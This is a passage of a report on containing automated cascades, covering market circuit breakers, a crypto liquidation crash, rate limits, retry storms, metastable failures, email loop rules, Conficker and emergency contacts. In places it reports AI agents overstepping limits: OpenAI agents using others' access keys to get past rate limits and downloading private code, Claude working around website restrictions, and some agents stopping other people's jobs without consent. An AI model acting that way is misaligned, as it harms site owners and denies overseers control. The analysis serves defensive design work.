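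To test this, Chen and his colleagues used E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from its next threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and returns skewed further toward losses, broadly as the model predicts. But the distance shrinks only when prices are falling, and sharp falls tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the circuit breaker caused.

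Other studies have produced conflicting results. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their upper daily price limit during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3% of its own circuit breaker. The sample was small, and the study concerns traders rushing to buy a rising stock before it reaches its limit, so it is indirect evidence about panic selling.

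The evidence against a magnet effect comes mostly from March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the four halts, the opposite of a rush. The Working Group pointed out that the index did not stick at either threshold. It fell past 7% and turned around at various points short of 13%, and on March 11 it fell 6.07% and never reached 7%. Both findings come from organizations that run exchanges. March 2020 might also show no magnet effect simply because the bad news had mostly arrived overnight. On March 16, traders had no time to rush because the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the opening.

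China is the better candidate for a magnet effect, because its first threshold was tight, the second was close behind it, and traders had enough time between them to react. The effect probably exists but depends heavily on where the threshold is. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited the Chinese experience when it suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%. The SEC kept 7%, partly because there had been only 16 falls that large since 1962.

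A different trigger might weaken the pull. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that the pull is weaker when volatility, not a price level, triggers the halt. Chen also doubts that price alone is a good trigger and would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Those signs are harder to define in advance than a 7% fall, and a rule that requires judgment takes longer to apply.

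### A crash with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade on many venues around the world, and no rule halts trading on all of them. On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that Bitcoin fell more than 14% from that day's high. On the exchange Binance, a smaller token called ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001.

Automated liquidation made the fall much worse. Many traders had borrowed from the exchanges to make larger bets. When a trader's losses reach a set limit, the exchange's software sells the trader's position. The sale lowers the price, which pushes the next borrower past the limit. No person approves these sales, and each exchange's software reacts to price drops caused by the software on other exchanges. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* puts the liquidations at $6.93 billion in the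 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC.

Traders who had tried to limit their risk were also exposed. If an exchange cannot sell a losing position for enough to cover the debt, it may forcibly close other customers' winning positions to balance its books. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* advises firms that use such positions as protection to plan for losing them. A firm that owned bitcoin and had bet against it to limit its risk could have the bet closed during the crash, which would give it a reason to sell its bitcoin.

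A 15-minute halt soon after 20:50 would have given borrowers time to prevent liquidation by adding money to their accounts, but only if all the large venues had halted. If only one had, prices would have kept falling elsewhere, and the halted venue's borrowers would have faced the entire drop when it reopened. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, notes that each crypto exchange has its own halt system or none, and argues that separate shutdowns and suspensions can deepen a fall by leading to more liquidations.

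There is no agreed figure for the size of the crash. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counted just over $5 billion in liquidations that day, about 17 times the usual amount, with the largest amounts at Binance, OKX and Bybit. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* put the total at $19 to $20 billion in 24 hours, with more than $10 billion at Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based venue. The difference is probably largely due to which venues each count includes. A halt across all venues would require a figure that everyone accepted within seconds, but analysts have not agreed on one after months of work.

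Jenna Wright of the trading company LMAX Group is more positive in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*. She considers the day a stress test that the market broadly passed, because the crash did not lead to a general breakdown like the one in 2022. That may well be right, but surviving the cascade does not show that the market had any way to stop it.

### Central banks prepare for AI trading agents

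Existing price halts apply regardless of who is trading, so they cover AI agents. Regulators are now asking whether these halts will be enough. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that AI models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to bring them about. Published thresholds could help an agent that had learned this, because they show exactly how far prices must fall to set off the next rush of sales.

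In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed, replying in April that it was running simulations and working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once.

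A halt for everyone is the natural response here, as it is for the shopping agents that all react to one price, but it may help less than it did in 2010. The five-second pause worked because somebody was willing to buy at the lower price. If most agents run on similar models, they could reach the same conclusion again during a 15-minute halt, and recovery would depend on people, or agents built differently, taking the other side.

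In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed possible new controls. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as calling it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes. The article also cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, though many of those uses are in lower-risk work than trading.

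Reports differ on what kind of off switch Breeden had in mind. Banking Exchange describes safeguards that would let firms halt their own AI-driven activity, while Computer Weekly describes ones that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. A market-wide halt would not have helped Knight Capital, which needed a way to stop its own trading. Some researchers have proposed a switch that would stop only AI agents. This would be new, and exchanges would first have to know which orders came from agents.

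### What a market halt depends on

Stock markets can halt trading for everyone at once because of several arrangements that took decades to build. Few of these arrangements were in place in the incidents with AI agents.

All the exchanges halt trading based on the same number, the S&P 500, which is public, changes every second and means the same thing to everyone. When about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working together in July 2026, no figure visible outside OpenAI changed. PyPI can count suspicious packages and a wiki can count edits, but no one combines these counts.

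Traders also have few other places to trade a halted stock. The United States has more than a dozen stock exchanges, but each stock's home exchange decides when trading in it resumes, and the others have to wait. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had more than ten websites to use, and closing one left the others open.

The stock exchanges have no choice about halting, either. They all follow the same SEC-approved rule, and brokers must accept it to get access to the market. CME has a different regulator and joined the halt by telephone, so futures stopped a minute late. Crypto exchanges have no common authority, so an exchange that wanted a joint halt could not have imposed one on the others.

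Every order reaches an exchange through a broker that the exchange can identify and cut off. Identifying the broker is less useful for quickly finding out what went wrong. US prosecutors took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large fake orders on the day of the flash crash. But an exchange can block a firm's bad orders without knowing why the firm is sending them. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew what the attacking agents were doing but did not know whose they were.

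After a halt, trading reopens with an auction that collects orders and finds one price before normal trading resumes. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its tests on July 7 while a route to the internet was still open.

Exchanges also have rules for cancelling trades, and after 2010 they replaced the improvised 60% threshold with limits set in advance. They can cancel a trade because it is only a record until shares and money change hands, which took three business days in 2010 and takes one now. But many of the things agents do to other organizations take effect immediately. For example, a cancellation rule could not have undone the download of private code from Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

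## Rate limits on shared services, and overload that feeds itself

Most online services rely on rate limits, a milder control than a market circuit breaker, which stops everyone at once. A rate limit caps how many requests or actions an account, an operator or a whole service may make in a given time. It is always on, so it can slow a cascade before anyone knows there is one. Rate limits work best against a single account that sends far too many requests. But a cascade may consist of a few requests from each of a thousand accounts, and a service they overload can stay overloaded after the requests stop.

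### The token bucket

The usual rate limit works like a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty exceeds the limit. Once the bucket is full, extra tokens are lost. An account whose bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens per second can therefore send at most b + rt requests in t seconds. If b is 100 and r is 10, the account can send up to 700 requests in a minute, including 100 at once.

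The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes three ways to handle a request that exceeds the limit: delay it, drop it, or mark it so that other machines give it lower priority. Dropping requests doesn't always reduce traffic, because a sender that gets no sign of failure may keep sending at full speed, and its requests still fill the connection leading to the rate limiter.

Services often limit requests over both short and longer periods. GitHub generally allows an account 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour (*Rate limits for the REST API*). An account sending 80 a minute would use up its hourly allowance in just over six minutes.

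### Accounts, operators and totals

Per-account limits add up, so 1,000 accounts that can each send 700 requests in a minute can together send 700,000. They reach that total only if they all send their bursts at the same moment. Unrelated customers rarely do this, but agents that run on the same model and react to the same event might.

Some of the cascades described earlier would also have stayed below any reasonable per-account limit. At their busiest, OpenAI's agents made nearly 80 edits an hour on DseWiki, and GitHub's limits would allow a single account six times that rate. The roughly 1,200 agents on the Artifactory message board each posted an average of about 58 messages and files over six days.

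When operators have many accounts, a limit per operator is much tighter than a limit per account. If every account on Moltbook could post ten times an hour, its 1.5 million agents could make 15 million posts an hour. If each of the 17,000 owners had ten posts an hour to share among their agents, the maximum would be 170,000. But enforcing the shared limit requires knowing which accounts belong to the same operator, and DseWiki's moderator could not have known that.

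A limit on total edits works without identifying who makes each one. A limit of ten a day would have been more than enough for DseWiki's human visitors and would have cut the agents' busiest week from about 13,000 edits to 70. But the agents could still have used up the limit every morning and prevented everyone else from editing. On Wikipedia, a total limit low enough to slow the agents would also stop thousands of human editors.

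GitHub's figures were the same in December 2024, so they are not a response to the agents of 2026. Some newer restrictions, such as PyPI's rule against adding files to old releases, limit the kind of action instead of the number. The effect of PyPI's rule is hard to measure without earlier attacks to compare with. Wikimedia's experience suggests that ordinary limits don't protect a large site from many clients. OpenAI's agents sent Wikimedia millions of requests, and at ten requests a second, a single client can send 864,000 in a day.

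### Retry storms

When a request fails, most software tries again. This is sensible when failures are rare, because the second attempt usually works. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish," since each one takes more of the server's time to improve one client's chances.

Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. Suppose a customer's app calls a shop's server, which calls an inventory service, which calls a storage service, which queries a database. Each of the four callers tries three times before reporting a failure. If the database is failing, the app makes three attempts, each of which leads the shop's server to make three of its own, and so on. The database receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, queries for one request, and a fifth caller would raise that to 243.

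Each layer looks reasonable on its own, because it makes only three attempts for each request it receives. If the layers belong to different companies, the owner of the database may be the only one who can see the surge, and it can't change the other companies' retry settings.

Retries can also turn a slight overload into a severe one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which the clients send again a second later along with the next 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 and refuses 200. The excess grows by 100 every second until the server crashes. Its traffic then moves to the remaining servers, which may crash too.

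### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose demand then falls to 9,000 requests a second, which the server used to handle easily. The server may still not recover, because retries add to the 9,000 and it wastes much of its time on requests that will fail anyway. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a common framework for metastable failures, which are overloads that persist after their cause has gone.

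An overload that feeds itself, called a metastable failure, needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, that keeps the system overloaded. A system can be vulnerable long before a trigger arrives. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. If most of them time out, few answers get back to refill the cache, and the overload continues even after the cache is working again.

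Operators run systems in this condition on purpose because it is much cheaper. In the example, the cache lets the same database support ten times as many requests. What triggers an overload is then partly luck, and if an operator fixes only the trigger, the sustaining effect remains and another trigger can start a new overload.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one at Twitter that they described with insider knowledge. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted just over three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so short metastable failures are probably missing from the sample. The researchers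 also had to use their judgment where reports were vague.

The engineer Brooker (2021) welcomed the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with similar problems. Metastable failures are still difficult to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulations and test versions of a service to find the conditions under which it becomes vulnerable. This requires modeling the whole service, which is hard inside one company and much harder when its parts belong to several.

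### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS rents computers and databases to a large share of the internet's services. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, one of its main databases, DynamoDB, lost its network address in the northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of the program that updates addresses interfered with each other. A slow copy applied an outdated plan, which the other copy then deleted. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current before it started but did not check again, the same mistake the hypothetical purchasing agent made when it kept negotiating under an old spending limit.

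Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. Another AWS system keeps a lease on each physical server and must renew it regularly to be able to start new virtual machines there. Many leases had expired because renewal depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress.

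AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other remedies, engineers restricted incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases, which emptied their queues. The original fault had ended nearly two hours before they took these steps. All the leases were back by 5:28. AWS calls the condition "congestive collapse." It closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, although the repeated work came from AWS's own systems rather than from customers' retries.

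The backlog then affected other systems. New machines started before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty, removed it, and put it back when the next check succeeded. This overloaded the health checks and set off automatic transfers that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off those transfers at 9:36 a.m. Apart from some leftover repairs, the last affected services recovered at about 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the database's address was restored.

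AWS has since promised to cap how much capacity the health checks can remove. A similar rate limit on automatic shutdowns would also help if companies automatically shut down every system that contains a package PyPI has quarantined, because it would reduce the damage from a false alarm.

AWS owned both the machines and the queues, so its engineers could empty the queues. A firm overloaded by other companies' agents can refuse their requests, but it can't empty the queues on those companies' systems.

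### Remedies for overload

#### Longer, random waits

A client can wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to some maximum. But if 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule, they all retry together. Each client should add a random amount, called jitter, to its wait. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead, so that any overload recurs in a pattern its engineers can recognize.

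Agents built on the same model may have a similar problem when they decide what to do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests so that the group could complete eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6 jobs. When each agent received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, the average was 5.12. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, but made no difference to groups running on Haiku, whose agents all kept choosing the same option. A random number can lead agents that would otherwise act alike to choose differently, but only if they use it, so it is safer to have ordinary code choose how long each agent waits.

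#### Fewer retries

Google recommends a budget for retries, such as 60 a minute for each running program. Once the budget is used up, failed requests are not retried. Amazon limits retries with a token bucket, and *Retry behavior* describes a default mode in the software AWS gives customers that combines growing random waits with a retry quota. If each of the four layers in the earlier example could add no more than 10% in retries, the load on the database would rise to at most 1.46 times its original level (1.1⁴), instead of 81 times.

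Besides adding load, retries can repeat an action that has already succeeded. A purchasing agent that gets no answer may resend an order that the supplier's software has already accepted. To prevent this, the agent's software can attach the same unique code to both attempts, and the supplier's software can ignore the second. Amazon Builders' Library advises against retrying actions with lasting effects unless the receiving system offers a protection like this.

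#### Shedding load

An overloaded service can refuse some requests immediately to keep enough capacity for the others. It might first drop background work, or requests whose senders have probably given up. Refusing a request has to use much less capacity than answering it, or the refusals will keep the service overloaded.

An overloaded service may need a surprisingly deep cut in traffic to recover. In an example from Google, a service works well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover. A fixed rate limit of 10,000 would not help, because it doesn't change with the number of working servers. More than half of the recoveries that Huang and colleagues studied involved direct load shedding.

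Google also warns that code for rare emergencies often fails when needed, and suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to test that code. An example from AI testing is the command for giving up that didn't work for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

#### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker sits in the code that calls another service. It has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

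1. **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
2. **Open:** Once failures pass a threshold, such as half of the last 100 requests, the breaker rejects every request immediately without contacting the service.
3. **Half-open:** After a set time, such as 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it returns to the open state and waits.

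A software circuit breaker lets requests resume only if its tests succeed, whereas US stock exchanges reopen after 15 minutes whether or not the panic is over. Each caller can also install its own breaker without anyone else's agreement. But thousands of breakers that open at the same time may also test at the same time, so their waiting times need jitter too.

Amazon's engineers have reservations about circuit breakers. A system with breakers has two very different modes, which makes it hard to test, and the breakers can considerably lengthen recovery. The engineers prefer to limit retries with a token bucket, which reduces the extra load without cutting off the service. That seems right for brief faults. But if an AI agent keeps sending harmful orders to a working service, neither method will help unless somebody defines those orders as failures, because the service reports each one as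 a success.

### How email stopped replying to itself

Email had feedback loops between organizations long before AI agents existed. If two people both turn on vacation replies, a message from one triggers the other's automatic reply, which triggers a reply in return, and the two programs could keep answering each other for weeks.

Mail servers stop forwarding loops by counting hops. Each server that passes a message on adds a line to its header, and a server that finds too many of these lines rejects the message. The hop count doesn't stop two vacation programs from replying to each other, because each reply is a new message whose count starts from zero.

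*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), published as internet standard RFC 3834, sets out separate rules for automatic replies. An automatic reply should carry a header field that marks it as automatic, and other programs should not answer a marked message. The reply can also have an empty return address, so other programs have nowhere to send an answer. A vacation program should send each person the same reply at most once every several days, seven by default.

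The seven-day rule stops the loop even if the marks are missing, because each of the two vacation programs sends one reply and then stops. The loop also ends if only one of them follows the rule, so an organization can protect itself without waiting for others to adopt it. Moore did not expect the rules to prevent deliberate attacks, because senders can easily forge addresses.

### Could a hop count travel with agents' requests?

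Google's servers already pass along a similar limit, a deadline, with their requests. If the first server allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before calling the second, the second has 23 left. If the second uses 4 before calling the third, the third has 19. A server drops the work once the deadline passes. Google also recommends passing on cancellations so that later servers stop working on requests nobody needs anymore.

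A hop count for agents could work in much the same way. Each automated action would carry a number, and any system that responded would attach a number one lower to its own actions. When the number reached zero, a person would have to approve the next step. With a branching ratio of 1.5 and a limit of five hops, a cascade would average about 21 actions before stopping.

The hop count limits how long a chain can get but not how widely it spreads. If every action sets off ten others, five hops allow 111,111 actions. An allowance that systems have to divide would be stricter. If the first action carried an allowance of 100 further actions, and each system split what it received among the actions it set off, the total could not exceed 101.

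Neither version would reliably catch the towel cascade from the start of this report. The hotel chain's order reaches the mill in one step and the subcontracted drivers in two or three, so a limit of five would let all of it through. A limit of one would stop it but also interrupt much ordinary trade. The divided allowance has the same problem because the cascade consists of only a few actions, one of which orders far too many towels.

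The count would also be lost wherever systems are not in direct contact. The scanners that installed mlflow-ui found it on PyPI, and the agents on DseWiki read a public page, so neither received a request that could have included a count. An agent might also leave the count out when it writes a new request, so its operator would have to add it with software the agent can't change.

Direct exchanges between two agents are a better fit, for example when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent keep answering each other's offers all night. Even there, a version of email's seven-day rule may be more practical. An operator could cap how many times its agent replies to the same counterpart before a person reviews the exchange. The cap works whether or not the other side cooperates.

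### Agents that share a limited resource

A rate limit protects a shared resource but doesn't determine who should use it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents working for different people divide such a resource. It compared a single agent that served everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 simulated scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

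In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for using an AI model. In one scenario, the researchers had 92 jobs that needed almost three times the budget, and a second limit capped use per minute. Each agent knew from its user's message how important that user's jobs were, but had to find out how important the other researchers' jobs were.

The results below are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third shows how often both an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the patient who was moved to make room got a new one.

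| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | A fix that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for an AI model | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority and having a lead drop the last item (97%) |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |
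| Group order or booking | Met a user's special request about twice as often as teams | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The separate agents did worst with the shared budget, and when they could not message one another they achieved only 7%. Many never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Others spent the budget on jobs they did not finish.

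Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a platform operator who looks only at total output might not notice the interference. AI judges decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check those judgments against human ones, though the main outcomes came directly from the logs.

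A platform that lowers its rate limits during an emergency can't assume that agents will give up their least important work. A lead agent could decide which work to drop inside one company, but competing companies are unlikely to accept a shared one. The platform could instead publish an order of priority and enforce it.

The checkout rule for group orders needs no lead either. In 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the user's request, but it had that message in front of it in only 47 to 67%. The researchers repeated failed runs with and without a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read everything. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% without it. The check controls a single important action, which a limit on the number of requests cannot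 do.

### When one permitted action is enough

Rate limits reduce the number of actions an agent can take in a given time, but one permitted action can still cause harm. Claude needed only three uploads to get mlflow-ui into fifteen scanners. Agents may also respond to a limit by looking for a way around it. OpenAI's agents used other people's access keys to get past limits on the FBI's statistics site, and Anthropic found in its October 2026 review that Claude's unintended actions on real websites mostly involved working around a restriction.

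Deducting more tokens for riskier actions solves part of the problem. Network engineers already do something similar when they deduct tokens by the byte, so that a large packet uses more of the allowance. Suppose the towel supplier gives each customer's agent a bucket of 100 tokens and deducts one token for every ten towels. An order for 400 towels uses 40 tokens and goes through. An order for 4,000 would need 400 tokens, more than the bucket can hold, so a person has to approve it. This stops the cascade at its first step. But the supplier has to know in advance which actions are risky, and an agent could split the order into smaller ones. The refill rate would at least spread those orders out, giving the manager more time to notice.

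A rate limit that slows a cascade without stopping it still helps, but only if someone uses the delay to intervene. In the earlier model, cutting off the cascade after ten one-minute rounds left an expected total of 690 actions. If rate limits had stretched each round to five minutes, only two rounds would have passed in those ten minutes, and the expected total would have been 25.

Other routes are harder to deal with, because a website's limit covers only that website. The operator can limit its agents' traffic where it leaves the operator's network, which would cover every site, including those that nobody has thought to protect. Such a limit could have flagged the tens of thousands of visits to a single news item at Vanderbilt. It would have to cover every connection the agents can use, including those meant only for installing software, such as Artifactory.

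## Emergency contacts between network operators and security teams

A rate limit can give people time to intervene, but the person who notices a cascade often can't stop it and has to find somebody at another organization who can. Internet network operators have dealt with this problem for decades and have set up a hotline, standard email addresses and an association of response teams. These work much better when the people involved already know one another.

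### How a warning reaches another network

Each independently run network on the internet has an identifying number, which also serves as its telephone number on the INOC-DBA hotline. If engineers notice that network 42 is misdirecting other people's traffic, they dial 42 and a preset group of phones rings there, as Upadhaya explains in *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System*. Packet Clearing House's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A* dates the service to 2002. The hotline connects network operations centers, security teams, internet exchanges and equipment makers' support staff.

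Todd (2015), who worked at Packet Clearing House, defended the hotline on a mailing list for North American network operators. A call goes straight to someone with authority to fix the problem, whereas an email may end up in a spam filter or at a help desk that doesn't know how to handle a sender who isn't a customer. The caller doesn't need to know the other network's name, country or time zone.

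But a hotline only helps if someone answers it. In the same discussion, the network executive Bob Evans wrote that his hotline phone had never rung. About a decade earlier, nobody had picked up the few times he called another network, so he began to ignore his own phone. Evans also asked whether a call at midnight would reach a person with the skills and access to correct a bad route. The stock exchanges avoid this problem because the New York Stock Exchange opens the conference call itself and keeps everyone on the line until trading resumes.

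By 2015 the hotline could not add new users, because its staff were busy building a replacement. WordDisk's *INOC-DBA*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports that Brazil's computer emergency response team took over running the hotline that year. Todd had noted that it was more popular in Latin America than in North America. It is unclear how many networks still answer it.

The usual way to report an attack is still to email an abuse address. RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, reserves the mailbox names "abuse," "noc" and "security" at every organization's domain for, respectively, complaints about users, network faults and security problems. The regional registries that hand out IP addresses also publish an abuse contact for each block of them. A victim looks up the IP address an attack came from and writes to the company responsible for it. That company finds the customer who was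 using the IP address and decides whether to suspend them.

Each lookup leads only one step back. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from an application on Modal, so a complaint about their traffic would have gone to Modal or to the company whose servers Modal rents. Modal would then have had to contact its customer, who would have found strangers running code in the application and had to look up the strangers' addresses.

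A newer standard, RFC 9116 (2022), describes a file called security.txt that an organization puts in a fixed place on its website. The file must give a way to contact the organization and a date after which readers should no longer trust the file. The expiry date helps because contact lists often go out of date without anyone noticing. The Dutch government has required the file on public-sector websites since 2023. However, the file is meant for people reporting security weaknesses, and the organization may not monitor the mailbox at night.

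FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, uses personal introductions instead of a public directory. It began in 1990, after response teams dealing with early internet worms found that they did not know how to reach one another, and now has hundreds of member teams worldwide. Existing members must sponsor each new team. If a server in Finland attacks a bank in Chile, the bank can call Chile's national team, which calls Finland's, which calls the hosting company. This takes more steps than emailing the hosting company directly, but each person contacted hears from someone they have reason to trust.

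### Conficker: one worm and a hundred countries

Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, led to one of the largest efforts to contain an automated threat through emergency contacts between network operators and security teams. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's report for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Conficker Working Group* (2011), cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

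Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 website names and tried to fetch new instructions from them. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names to control millions of machines. But researchers could calculate the same list in advance, so defenders could register or block the names first.

They did this through an informal group that included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, the registries that sell website names, and ICANN, which coordinates those registries. The group could not give anyone orders. Each registry blocked names in its own part of the internet, so nobody needed access to the infected computers or permission from their owners.

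In February 2009, the author released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, using registries worldwide. The group had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of more than 100 countries. It blocked most of the names, which The Rendon Group attributes mainly to support from ICANN and the national registries.

The longer list made each mistake less harmful for the defenders. According to an analysis by the research institute SRI International, a computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day. A single name that the group missed would reach about 1% of the infected computers that day, whereas a missed name on the old list could have reached all of them. Missing several names could still expose many computers. If the malware's author had obtained 50 names, a tenth of a percent of the list, about 39% of the computers would have tried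 at least one of them that day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With one name a day for a month, the author would have reached about 26%.

#### What the group could not do

The Working Group told The Rendon Group that its biggest failure was that it did not clean up the infected computers. Millions were still infected when the report came out. Some members thought the group should have worked with internet providers on cleanup from the start, while others doubted that a complete cleanup was realistic. Similarly, when PyPI quarantines a package, it does not remove the copies people have already installed.

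The working group seems to have overstated its success in keeping the author from gaining control of the infected computers, which it considered its biggest achievement. Nearly a million computers received the February version despite the blocking, and that version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without using any website name. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that another version became active on already infected computers in April. The Rendon Group's verdict is based on interviews with 15 of the working group's own members, who also reviewed the draft. Still, the worm never caused the large-scale damage that many experts feared, probably in part because of the blocking.

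Much of the report's advice is administrative. The volunteers burned out, so the report recommends that future groups rotate duties and hire two or three people to keep track of the work. Future groups should also agree early on who may use and publish shared data. The group had alerted the US government through personal acquaintances, and the report recommends an official channel instead.

AI agents would be harder to contain in this way. Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated which wiki its agents would use next. With Conficker, defenders had a list of exactly where the infected machines would look next, and it changed only once a day. The group still needed weeks to bring in all the registries.

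### Most warnings from strangers go unread

Members of the Conficker group knew who was writing to them, but researchers have run several experiments in which the recipient had never heard of the sender.

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) started with more than 44,000 websites that had known weaknesses and sent 35,832 reports through different channels. Recipients viewed only 2,064 of the reports, or 5.8%. About 40% of those who viewed a report fixed the problem, so about 23 of every 1,000 reports sent led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the websites were still vulnerable.

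The content of a message has some effect, though it matters less than whether anyone reads the message. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues contacted thousands of networks about three kinds of weakness, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. Writing directly to the network's listed contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best. It raised the share of contacts who fixed something by 11 percentage points over a group that received no message. Going through national response teams worked less well, and reminders did not help.

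In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock and his colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 websites, this time testing social media and the telephone as well as email. Neither was clearly better than email. Spam filters stopped many of the messages, and some people who read one did not trust it.

Trust can be improved. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) wrote to the owners of 4,754 websites that were violating privacy rules, probably by accident. When computer scientists sent an email about a privacy problem, 33.9% of the owners fixed it. When a legal research group sent a paper letter about a legal violation, 76.3% did. In a control group that received no message, 9.2% fixed the problem. The letter was the most effective message in the experiment, but letters take days to arrive.

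Setting up a relationship before an emergency helps and takes no time away from the response. In *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Li, Ho and colleagues studied 760,935 incidents in which Google detected that attackers had taken over a website. Google could write directly to owners who had registered with its service for website managers. These messages raised the chance of a cleanup by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. Owners who register are probably more attentive anyway, so the messages may not account for all of the improvement.

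An AI company that warns a stranger about its own agent has the added problem that "our software broke into your system" looks like the start of a scam. Anthropic sent notices to three affected organizations on July 27, 2026, and by July 30 had reached two of them but not the third. That rate is much higher than 5.8%, as one would expect from a well-known company writing three personal messages.

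### Permission to act

A warning can also have no effect even when it reaches the right person. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with the Mirai worm. Emailing customers had no measurable effect on cleanup compared with sending no message. When the provider instead cut off customers' normal internet access and showed them instructions for removing the worm, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. The trial covered only 220 customers, and most infections disappeared even when customers weren't notified, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. But because the provider controlled the connection, it could contain an infection without first persuading anyone to act.

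An outsider usually has neither the control needed to stop an attack nor the legal right to use it. Under the security.txt standard, the file's presence does not give anyone permission to test a website's security. Someone who sees an attack and has the skills to stop it may therefore break the law by trying.

#### The emergency line for crypto projects

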